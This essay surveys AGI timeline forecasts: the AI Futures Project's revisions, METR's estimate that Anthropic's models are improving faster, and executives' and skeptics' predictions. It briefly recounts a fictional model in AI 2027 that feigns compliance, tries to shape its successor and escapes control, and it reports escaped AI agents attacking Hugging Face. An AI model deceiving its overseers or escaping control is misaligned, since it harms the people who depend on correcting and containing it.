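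The 40-year drop at the top of the table is much less certain than it looks. Between 2018 and early 2020 Kokotajlo raised his probability for 2040 by only ten points, and the 20-year move in the median depends on how Lifland filled in the rest of the curve. The point of no return could also come before TED-AI, so Kokotajlo's TED-AI median in November 2020 may have been later than 2030.

The figures from 2022 onward are firmer. In January 2025 Kokotajlo's median was still 2027, about two and a half years away, and a year later it was nearly five years away. One year without AGI explains only a small part of the increase, so he had come to expect slower progress.

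| When | Lifland's median | Where the date comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Close to Karnofsky's probabilities for transformative AI |
| July 2022 | 2050 | He had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU |
| January 2024 | 2038 | He does not remember exactly, but probably GPT-4 and Cotra's revision |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly time spent around people with shorter timelines |
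| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from the group's first model, and high scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills |
| April 2025 | 2031 | The finished version of that model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and "downlift", meaning evidence that AI tools slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | The finished new model, with his own adjustments |
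| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding |

Lifland's median moved earlier by 29 years over a four-year period, then later by four years over seven months. One of his reasons for moving it earlier is weak evidence about AI. In 2021 he discounted early dates because he thought people who work on AI safety were biased toward them, but in 2024 he moved his median earlier partly because he was spending a lot of time with such people. They may have had good arguments, but he doesn't record which ones persuaded him.

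### A story about the most likely year

*AI 2027*, which the group published in April 2025, tells the story of a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. OpenBrain builds a superhuman coder, then a superhuman AI researcher, then superintelligence, all within months of each other in 2027. One of its models, Agent-4, has its own aims but pretends to comply, and it tries to shape the model that will replace it. In one ending the company slows down and regains control, and in the other it races on and loses control permanently.

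When the group began the first draft in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027 and Lifland's was 2038. By publication the medians were 2028 and 2031, so neither man thought AGI would probably arrive by the end of 2027. They had chosen that year for the title because it was the modal year. That is a reasonable choice for a story, which has to be set at a particular time, but the title doesn't convey the range of years they considered possible. The group later added a paragraph on its uncertainty to the foreword.

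Even careful readers got the timing of Kokotajlo's forecast change wrong. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* attributes his move to a 2028 median to events after AI 2027 was published, but he had announced the change two months before publication.

### What the newspapers compared

In January 2026, after the group released its new model, The Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Independent, Inc, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post ran similar stories. The AI Futures Project found three kinds of error in them.

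Some articles implied that the group had been confident of a 2027 arrival. Some compared the old modal year with a new figure of a different kind. The Washington Post, for example, compared 2027 with Kokotajlo's new median, which made his forecast appear to have moved by about three and a half years. His median had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, and the peak of his curve, as Ord reproduces it, had moved by only one year, from 2027 to 2028.

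Other articles used the date that the group's website displayed by default, which was a third kind of figure. The group usually runs its model many times with random values for the many uncertain inputs and takes the median result. The website instead ran it once with every input at its middle value, which can give a quite different date. The inputs were also Lifland's, but several newspapers attributed the result to Kokotajlo. The website did state whose inputs they were, and the group has since switched the default to Kokotajlo's. The group also admitted that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently, so the reporters were not entirely to blame.

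### From the length of a task to a date

The group's forecasting models mostly started from METR's tests, which rate software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. AI models tend to succeed on the short tasks and fail on the long ones. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A stricter version requires success 80% of the time, which gives a shorter horizon.

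At the start of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, about five hours. Planned Obsolescence reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks long enough to test Opus 4.6, and for many of those it had guessed how long a person would take.

The growth rate of the time horizon is easier to measure than its current value. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR time horizons now 10x year* gives about three and a half months for the newest models, compared with METR's original estimate of seven. That change raises annual growth from about 3.3-fold to about tenfold.

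To get a date from this trend, a forecaster has to decide how long a horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers. The group's milestone is the *Automated Coder*, reached when a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coders. The forecaster counts the doublings between today's horizon and the required one, then multiplies by the doubling time. If AI can reliably do one-hour tasks and needs to do tasks that take a working year, about 2,000 hours, its horizon must double 11 times. At five months per doubling, that takes about four and a half years.

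The group's full model uses the required horizon to set a level of *effective compute*, training computation adjusted for better software. It then simulates how fast developers reach that level, with AI doing a growing share of the work. Later stages of the model cover the automation of research judgment and the intelligence explosion that might follow.

### Titotal's critique

The first version of this approach, which accompanied *AI 2027*, had two variants. One extended the time horizon trend, and the other added estimates of how much harder real programming is than benchmark tasks. They gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly harder than the Automated Coder.

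In June 2025 a pseudonymous blogger, titotal, published a long critique of both. One main target was the shape of the growth curve. In many of the model's runs, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the next takes four and a half, and infinitely many doublings take 50 months in total, so AI reaches any required horizon within that time.

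With a curve of this kind, the forecast date barely depends on how capable today's AI is. If the first doubling takes five months, an AI that can do one-hour tasks reaches a 2,000-hour horizon in about 34 months. An AI that can do only one-second tasks, a horizon 3,600 times shorter, gets there in about 45 months, less than a year later. With constant doubling times, the same gap would add nearly five years. The date therefore comes mostly from the assumed curve and only slightly from METR's measurements.

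Titotal also argued that the authors had too little evidence for their input values and, according to Longterm Wiki's summary, that at least six other stories would fit the same data. The second point is a strong objection to high confidence in 2027, which the authors had said they did not have.

Lifland agreed with parts of the critique and promised several changes. He also apologized for having updated the published forecast without announcing it. At first he replied that the criticisms weren't strong enough to move the group's median much or to rule out superhuman coders by 2027 as a serious possibility. He then amended this to say the corrections might well move the median significantly. In July he moved his own median from 2031 to 2033, citing the corrections and the evidence that AI tools slowed programmers.

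He also gave weight to the chance that the model was flawed or missing something, so his own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the model gave 2027 and 2028. The doubling time later shrank, as AI 2027 had assumed it might, but a few years of data can't distinguish the forecast's curve from many others.

The group then rebuilt the model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released on December 31, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the first model had. This was in significant part because the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated, though that expectation did not hold up for long.

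### April and August 2026

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030. They gave four reasons:

- They switched to version 1.1 of METR's measure, on which the horizon grew faster.
- They added newly tested models: Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- They shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.
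- Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The first two reasons contribute to the third, so Kokotajlo effectively changed only two numbers. A simplified version that starts from a one-hour horizon shows their effect.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon required | 3 working years | 1 working year |
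| Doublings needed | 12.6 | 11 |
| Doubling time | 5.5 months | 4 months |
| Time to get there | 69 months | 44 months |

The shorter doubling time accounts for about 19 of the 25 months saved, and the lower requirement for the other six. The full model gave a smaller change of about a year and a half. METR can keep measuring the doubling time, but the requirement rests on Kokotajlo's impression of one model. In the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader who did not expect AI to match mechanical engineers or architects "anytime soon" asked whether TED-AI included such visual and spatial work, and the answer could change the date by years.

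By August the group had become somewhat less confident in the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added two other ways of estimating the date.

Their preferred method uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so they track uplift minus 1 and assume it grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20, and the doubling time at five months. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028.

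Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time for coding uplift was a compromise. In Anthropic's staff surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of two months. The group lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the latest model, Mythos Preview, was well above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it again out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. A METR study had found much lower uplift, between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was an underestimate because people who valued AI were less willing to take part.

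The other new method uses AI company revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score on many benchmarks. It still requires a guess at how much a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder. All three methods gave Kokotajlo about the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. The methods are less independent than they seem, because he chose the inputs for each, although he says he did not work out the results while choosing.

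The August update also changed what the dates mean. The group had never been clear about whether its forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, and it decided that future forecasts would assume development as fast as is technically feasible. Forecasts from before and after August are therefore not strictly comparable, and this change alone should give the newer forecasts slightly earlier dates.

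### METR's November estimate

On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Over eleven weeks its staff had interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR judged that the models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the pace were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous.

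The public evidence is mainly Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 its scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. This result depended heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as a single jump, with progress otherwise at its old pace.

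METR then guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025, when the speedup began. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is consistent with that view. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, a new kind of model that developers could have built without help from AI.

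Readers can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it withheld the information because it could help other developers go faster. According to Brinsa, METR told readers they would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

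In August Anthropic publicly put the speedup from AI at less than a factor of 2. Its central estimate in the private version, which has been disclosed, was just under 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

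### A forecast of 2027 again

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that METR's figures imply AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. A simple calculation gives about the same result, since 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is a factor of 1.74. They noted that this was five months ahead of the same point in *AI 2027*.

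Less than three months earlier, their model had given a speedup of 1.7 or more by November a probability of under 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive in the group. The group had lengthened its timelines in December 2025 because it expected little speedup before coding was fully automated, and METR's estimate contradicted that assumption.

The new forecasts concern the *Superhuman AI Researcher*, the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best humans working without AI. In August Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. Now all of the forecasters thought it would likely arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They put the chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Kokotajlo had the shortest timelines of the group before November. If he is still near the top of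 that range, his AGI median is back in 2027, where it was from 2022 to the start of 2025.

They reached these figures in several ways. A straight-line extension of recent gains in AI's research judgment gave July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty in the inputs. Extending Anthropic's data on how many research tasks it had automated gave late 2027, and extending staff reports of uplift gave mid-2028. In the runs of their old model where AI sped progress up 1.7-fold by November 2026, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Keeping only the runs that also had a speedup of just 1.2-fold in May moved that median later.

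The February date is the least convincing of these. It comes from the few runs that matched a fact that was unlikely under the model. If the model is missing something, those runs may have reached the right speedup for the wrong reason. The extrapolations don't have this problem, but they depend on trends that are about a year old, and partly on what staff say about their own productivity.

The group said it did not know why the model had failed. It considered both wrong inputs and structural flaws, and called its results highly preliminary. One clue is that in the runs that matched METR's figure, AI's research judgment in September 2026 was usually better than in the group's simpler calculation, at about the level of a median human researcher. The group also concluded that uplift must recently have grown faster for each point of progress on the capabilities index.

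### Why twice as fast may be a very large effect

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explained why people would have to work much more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Progress comes from training compute and better algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only labor speeds up, labor has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Researchers who move faster also use up the easy ideas sooner, so she put the labor speedup needed today at perhaps 10 times. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff had reported that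 the best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

This match between the two numbers is suggestive, but METR itself treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra's argument also works in reverse, so people who find a tenfold labor speedup hard to believe should doubt that AI caused most of the acceleration.

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) he explained why he had changed his mind. His earlier calculation had used a sevenfold speedup, which would mean that Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their headcount to keep frontier AI. Tadepalli calculated that this implies a labor speedup of about 1.3 and overall progress only 10% to 12%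 faster.

The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI asked its researchers to choose between frontier AI and GPT-5.2, which is also useful. The true speedup over having no AI must be larger, but it would have to be several times larger to come near Cotra's estimate.

Tadepalli also noticed that METR had ruled out training compute as the cause but had not ruled out compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. If experiment compute had grown to twice its trend level, that alone would make progress about 1.24 times as fast, according to a model of Greenblatt's, and would leave less for AI to explain. The AI Futures Project's 1.7 depends directly on the 80% share, so this objection matters more to its forecast than doubt about whether progress has sped up at all. At METR's low figure of 1.3, the same calculation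 gives a speedup from AI of only about 1.2, close to the 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for the year.

His other main objection is about the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to TED-AI. Many people with long timelines accept that AI speeds up AI research, but argue that it will still need data from the outside world before it can match experts in other fields. METR studied only the speedup, so its assessment doesn't address this argument. This is a good reason to trust the group's forecast for the AI researcher more than its forecast for TED-AI.

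Mowshowitz, who had moved to short timelines before the assessment, also thought the group had gone too far. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slowed down. On that view, Kokotajlo's August median was about right, and the November update was an overreaction to one assessment of one company.

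## People from the AI companies: Amodei, Hassabis, Altman, Musk and Aschenbrenner

Kokotajlo and Lifland publish the inputs behind their dates, so readers can dispute each input. The people who run the leading AI companies mostly give dates in essays, interviews and social media posts, usually without a probability. There is reason to listen to them because they can use models that nobody outside their companies has seen, but also reason for suspicion because they need investors' money.

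### Dario Amodei

Amodei left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, which he runs. He gives dates for *powerful AI*, which he defined in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and again in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, uses a computer as a remote worker would, and works alone on tasks that take days or weeks. It runs as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. This is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI.

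| When | Capability | Date given or implied |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Powerful AI | As early as 2026, or much later |
| January 2025 | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | Most likely 2026–2027 |
| March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code | June to September 2025 |
| March 2025 | AI writing essentially all code | Perhaps March 2026 |
| January 2026 | Powerful AI | Perhaps 2027–2028, very probably within a few years |

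The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* interpreted "much longer" in Amodei's 2024 essay as an admission that he had no clear timeline. By January 2025, he was calling 2026–2027 the most likely period, according to a collection of dated quotations kept by Glenn Lockwood.

A year later Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be one to two years away and presented this as what he had said in 2024. But 15 months had passed, so his earliest date was now about a year later. He had also become more confident, seeing a "decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years and a "very strong chance" within the next few. He probably gave the rest of the decade more probability than before.

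Amodei's reasons were that AI had improved smoothly for a decade as developers used more computation, and that AI was now writing much of Anthropic's code, which sped up work on the next models. He thought AI might be building its successors on its own within one to two years.

Amodei's forecast about code is easier to check, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks it as missed. It was wrong about programmers in general, but if Amodei meant his own company, he was at most about four months late. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January 2026 that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. He now stresses that writing all the code is very different from doing a software engineer's whole job, which includes testing and deciding what to build next. Someone who took the 2025 forecast as a prediction about jobs would have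 been misled even if it had come true on time.

### Demis Hassabis

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google, and chairs it. He uses AGI to mean a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Fortune (2023) reported in May 2023 that he thought it could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away". In March 2025 he said it was five to ten years away, or 2030 to 2035.

Hassabis shortened his AGI estimate twice in 2026. Early in the year he moved to three to five years, which Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO* reported as about 2030. According to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”* (2026), a Chinese news report, he repeated that estimate in June, give or take a year. In October he told *The Wall Street Journal* that AGI would take two to three years.

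Over 19 months, the midpoint of his range moved more than three years earlier, from late 2032 to spring 2029. Including the time that had passed, it was five years closer than before.

Hassabis doesn't seem to have brought his AGI date closer by lowering his standard for AGI. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes the "Einstein test" he proposed in February 2026. An AI would receive only scientific knowledge from before 1901 and would have to work out, without hints, what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. Few people could pass that test, so it is arguably stricter than his own definition. He has said much less about why his date moved. In April he named computing power as the biggest bottleneck.

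### Sam Altman

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made claims about several different capabilities. Most are hedged with words such as "possible" or "may".

| When | Capability | Date given or implied | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Superintelligence | Possibly "a few thousand days" | Open |
| January 2025 | First AI agents "join the workforce" | Perhaps 2025 | Disputed |
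| June 2025 | Systems that can figure out novel insights | Likely 2026 | Came true, at least in mathematics |
| June 2025 | Robots that do tasks in the real world | Perhaps 2027 | Open |
| October 2025 | An "AI research intern" | September 2026 | OpenAI says it met the goal |
| October 2025 | A fully automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Open |
| August 2026 | An internal system he would call AGI | End of 2026 | Open |

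Morris (2024) reported Altman's prediction in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*. Two thousand days from Altman's post is March 2030, and three thousand is December 2032. OpenAI had said in May 2023 that superintelligence might be achievable within ten years, so the change was smaller than the new phrase made it sound.

AI Forecast Ledger grades Altman's claim about agents as missed. That seems harsh, because he said only that it might happen, and programmers were giving real work to AI agents by the middle of 2025. The grade depends on what counts as joining the workforce. The research intern goal is also hard to score from outside, because OpenAI both set it and judged whether it had been met. Constantin (2026), in *‘We now have an AI research intern’*, reports that Altman announced the intern on 29 September, just before the deadline.

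Altman's use of "AGI" makes his dates hard to compare. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" (VentureBeat 2025). That August he called AGI "not a super-useful term". A year later he used it again, telling *TIME* that OpenAI was "not quite yet" there but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year (Heath 2026, *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, quoted in Lockwood). Eight days after the interview came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that humanity had entered the age of AGI. Outsiders can't settle which of them was right, since OpenAI chooses the definition and controls the system.

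Altman's timeline for superintelligence has clearly shortened, though by an unknown amount. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) quotes him telling Heath that a year earlier he had not expected to be on a "short-term trajectory to superintelligence" and now thought it might happen. On a podcast released on 6 December 2026, he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", the point at which AI progress outruns human understanding. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he gave no date and said he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029.

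### Elon Musk

Musk co-founded OpenAI, later left it and built a competitor. In November 2014 he posted a comment on the website Edge and soon removed it. *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a post on LessWrong, preserves the text, and *Elon Musk thinks robots could turn on us* (Benson, 2014) reported it at the time. Musk wrote that the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" was within five years, "10 years at most". He said he did not mean narrow AI, and that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast the field was moving.

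| When | Capability or event | Deadline | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Something seriously dangerous | 2019, or 2024 at most | Passed |
| July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans | Before mid-2025 | Passed |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | About the end of 2025 | Passed |
| April 2024 | AI with more total capacity than all humans | 2029 | Open |
| December 2025 | AGI | 2026 | Weeks left |
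| January 2026 | AI smarter than any one human | End of 2026 | Weeks left |
| January 2026 | AI smarter than all humanity together | About 2031 | Open |
| August 2026 | AI superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | Open |
| September 2026 | AI better than people in every field | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | Open |

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and skeptic who says Musk ignored his offers to bet on these forecasts, compares Musk's claims from April 2024 and August 2026. In those 28 months the deadline slipped by two years, from the end of 2025 to the end of 2027. In April 2024 Musk also put AI surpassing humanity's collective intelligence five years away, and *马斯克在达沃斯预测:AI将在5年内超越全人类集体智慧* (李, 2026) reports that he still put it five years away at Davos in January 2026. Of the five people here, Musk comes closest to the moving horizon that Armstrong and Sotala found in older predictions.

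In his defense, the milestones are not identical. Free Press Journal's *'AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End'* explains that "superhuman at anything digital" covers research, legal work and design as well as coding. That is more demanding than being smarter than one person in some unstated sense. His September claim, reported in Jin's (2026) *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*, is broader still. But he never defined the earlier milestones, and his new dates suggest he doesn't think AI has met them.

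Musk's 2014 warning is harder to grade because it was about a risk, which can be real even if nothing happens. Nothing that fits the warning had happened by November 2024. The closest match came in 2026, when escaped AI agents attacked Hugging Face. Musk had written that the companies hoped to stop bad systems "escaping into the Internet", so he described the kind of danger fairly well but expected it too early.

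### Leopold Aschenbrenner's arithmetic

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI until the company fired him in April 2024. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". By AGI he meant models able to do the work of an AI researcher. Unlike the four executives, he explained how he arrived at his date.

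He measured growth in effective computation in *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten. Training GPT-2, released in 2019, took about 4 × 10²¹ operations. Training GPT-4, released in 2023, took between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵. That is a 2,000- to 10,000-fold increase, or roughly 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude. He counted better algorithms as further growth because they let developers get more from each operation.

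| Source of growth | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| More computation | 3.5–4 orders of magnitude | 2–3 |
| Better algorithms | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| Total | 4.5–6 | 3–6, with a best guess of about 5 |

Both trends run at about half an order of magnitude a year, so together they give a tenfold gain each year. The end of 2027 is nearly five years after GPT-4's release, so the total gain by then would be almost five orders of magnitude, or close to 100,000-fold.

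Aschenbrenner added a third source of progress, which he called "unhobbling" and did not measure on the same scale as the other two. It means giving a model things like time to reason, tools and memory so that it can use abilities it already has. He expected these changes to turn a chatbot into something like a remote colleague.

In the last step of his argument, Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and argued that another jump of the same size should lead to AI that can do an expert's work. He wrote that hundreds of millions of copies could then automate AI research, and that superintelligence might follow within about a year.

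The trend has held up well. In the data Alexander reviewed, computation and algorithms each brought yearly gains close to the 3.2-fold that Aschenbrenner assumed. The data only partly test his forecast, because they begin in 2020 and include years he used to fit the line. Unhobbling has also gone roughly as he described. GPT-4 could complete software tasks that take a skilled person a few minutes, and by early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 could often complete tasks that take about 12 hours.

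The analogy is much weaker, because the arithmetic does not establish how many orders of magnitude separate a high-school student from a researcher. If the gap were seven, the same trends would give about 2030. His forecast is still unresolved, and his date looks more plausible now than it did when he wrote. The AI Futures Project's November forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding version of his milestone, falls in the same year. A single forecast cannot show whether its author keeps pushing dates back, but his date has come one year closer each year, while Musk's has not.

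### Selling a date or seeing it first

Several writers suspect that the executives' dates are sales talk. TechSpot pointed out that Altman made his "few thousand days" forecast while OpenAI was trying to raise $6 billion to $6.5 billion. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 argued in *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026) that Altman had to show investors AGI before OpenAI's planned 2027 stock market listing, because a rival already making a profit would list first. Marcus argues that Musk's missed predictions consistently favor his share price. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) compared many of Altman's statements to "hustles" or "pitches".

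This explanation fits the order of the dates quite well. Musk and Altman, who depend heavily on outside money, have tended to give early dates, while Hassabis, whose lab belongs to a very profitable company, has usually given later ones. But people who expect AI soon are also more likely to start an AI company, so the same order could arise without any salesmanship.

A constant incentive also cannot explain why a forecast changed. Hassabis had the same reasons to promise early AGI in 2025 as in 2026, but his date moved by more than three years. The executives have not always played up progress, either. In January 2025, when rumors spread that OpenAI had achieved AGI, Altman told fans to cut their expectations 100-fold (Fortune, 2025). This is weak evidence of candor, since a company also has a commercial reason to avoid disappointing customers at its next release.

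The rival explanation is that insiders know more. Amodei appeals to this when he writes of watching progress "from within Anthropic" and seeing how the next few months of models are shaping up. Insiders do have an advantage, but it covers only the months between a model's internal use and its release, so it should help much more with a forecast for next year than with one for 2032. Musk cited inside knowledge of DeepMind in 2014, and his forecast was still wrong.

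Timing alone rarely shows whether a forecast came from commercial incentives or from early knowledge of technical progress. OpenAI was raising money when Altman wrote of "a few thousand days", but that same month it had also released o1, its first reasoning model, which he had seen before the public did.

Forecast errors are more useful for judging whether the dates reflect private knowledge or sales talk. Private knowledge should make short-range forecasts fairly accurate, with misses in both directions, while sales talk should make them nearly always too early. The clear misses here, Musk's and Amodei's, were too early. But Todd found that company leaders came closer to the outcome than other groups and were only slightly too optimistic, which suggests that their forecasts combined real information with some salesmanship.

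It would also help to know what these people say when they could be penalized for exaggerating. A company that misleads investors in its listing documents can face lawsuits, so a date that appears in interviews but not in the prospectus would deserve less trust. Large contracts for computing power show that a company expects demand for AI, but they could be profitable even if AI is merely useful, so they don't help tell a 2027 forecast from a 2035 one. Forecasts from former employees are another check. Kokotajlo kept a 2027 median after he left OpenAI, when he no longer had a company to promote. Aschenbrenner is harder to judge because he went on to found an investment firm that bets on AI. He profits if other investors come to believe him, but he loses money if he is wrong.

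The best evidence so far came from METR's November assessment of Anthropic. In January Amodei had written that AI was already speeding up the company's work substantially. In August the AI Futures Project's model, built on public data, still implied that a speedup as large as the one METR found was very unlikely. METR's finding was closer to Amodei's account. Anthropic's public figure for the speedup had also been vaguer than its private one, which would be an odd choice for a company trying to excite investors. But METR relied partly on interviews with staff, and it measured the current pace of research, not the arrival date of powerful AI. A more direct test would be for an outside group to record executives' private forecasts now and publish them beside their public ones once the forecast dates have passed.

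## Skeptics: Rodney Brooks, Gary Marcus, Yann LeCun, and Narayanan and Kapoor

AI company executives usually predict that AI will reach some level by a given year. The best-known skeptics more often argue that it will not do so before a given year, or that the year matters little. They make three different claims, and an event that refutes one may not refute the others. A *later-date* claim is that AGI will arrive much later than safety advocates and company leaders expect. A *wrong-method* claim is that developers cannot reach AGI by their current method of training ever larger language models. A *wrong-question* claim is that the arrival date of AGI is a poor guide to when AI will change people's lives, because that depends on how fast people and organizations adopt it.

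Rodney Brooks mostly makes later-date claims, Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun make wrong-method claims, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the wrong-question claim.

### Brooks and his scorecard

Brooks is a roboticist who built humanoid robots at MIT and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about driverless cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight. He promised to score them every New Year's Day until 2050, when he will have just turned 95. In most of them, he predicts that something will not happen before a given year. In a few, he predicts that something will happen by a given year, and in some, that it will not happen in his lifetime, by which he means before 2050.

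In his eighth yearly review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his predictions had held up pretty well and had been a little too optimistic overall, though he thinks many readers in 2018 found them very pessimistic. In the middle of the year, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he scored seven more predictions early because he considered their outcomes certain. That left 19 open, none due before 2030.

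A prediction that something will happen no earlier than 2028 comes true if it happens in 2028, in 2060 or never, so Brooks can get it wrong only by being too pessimistic. His score is therefore good evidence that he seldom underestimated progress in the areas he chose, but weak evidence that he knew when things would happen.

His predictions about AI itself, leaving out the practical jobs he expected robots to do, are few:

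| Prediction in 2018 | Date | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The popular press runs stories that the era of deep learning is over | By 2020 | Any such stories were wrong |
| The field agrees on a "next big thing" beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Large language models in 2023, but they use deep learning |
| A chatbot keeps long-term context and doesn't easily fall into obvious patterns | In the lab no earlier than 2023, in use in 2025 | Roughly on time |
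| An AI system has a continuous existence, at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 | Open |
| A robot seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |
| A robot understands its own existence, or that of people, as a six-year-old understands people | Not before 2050 | Open |

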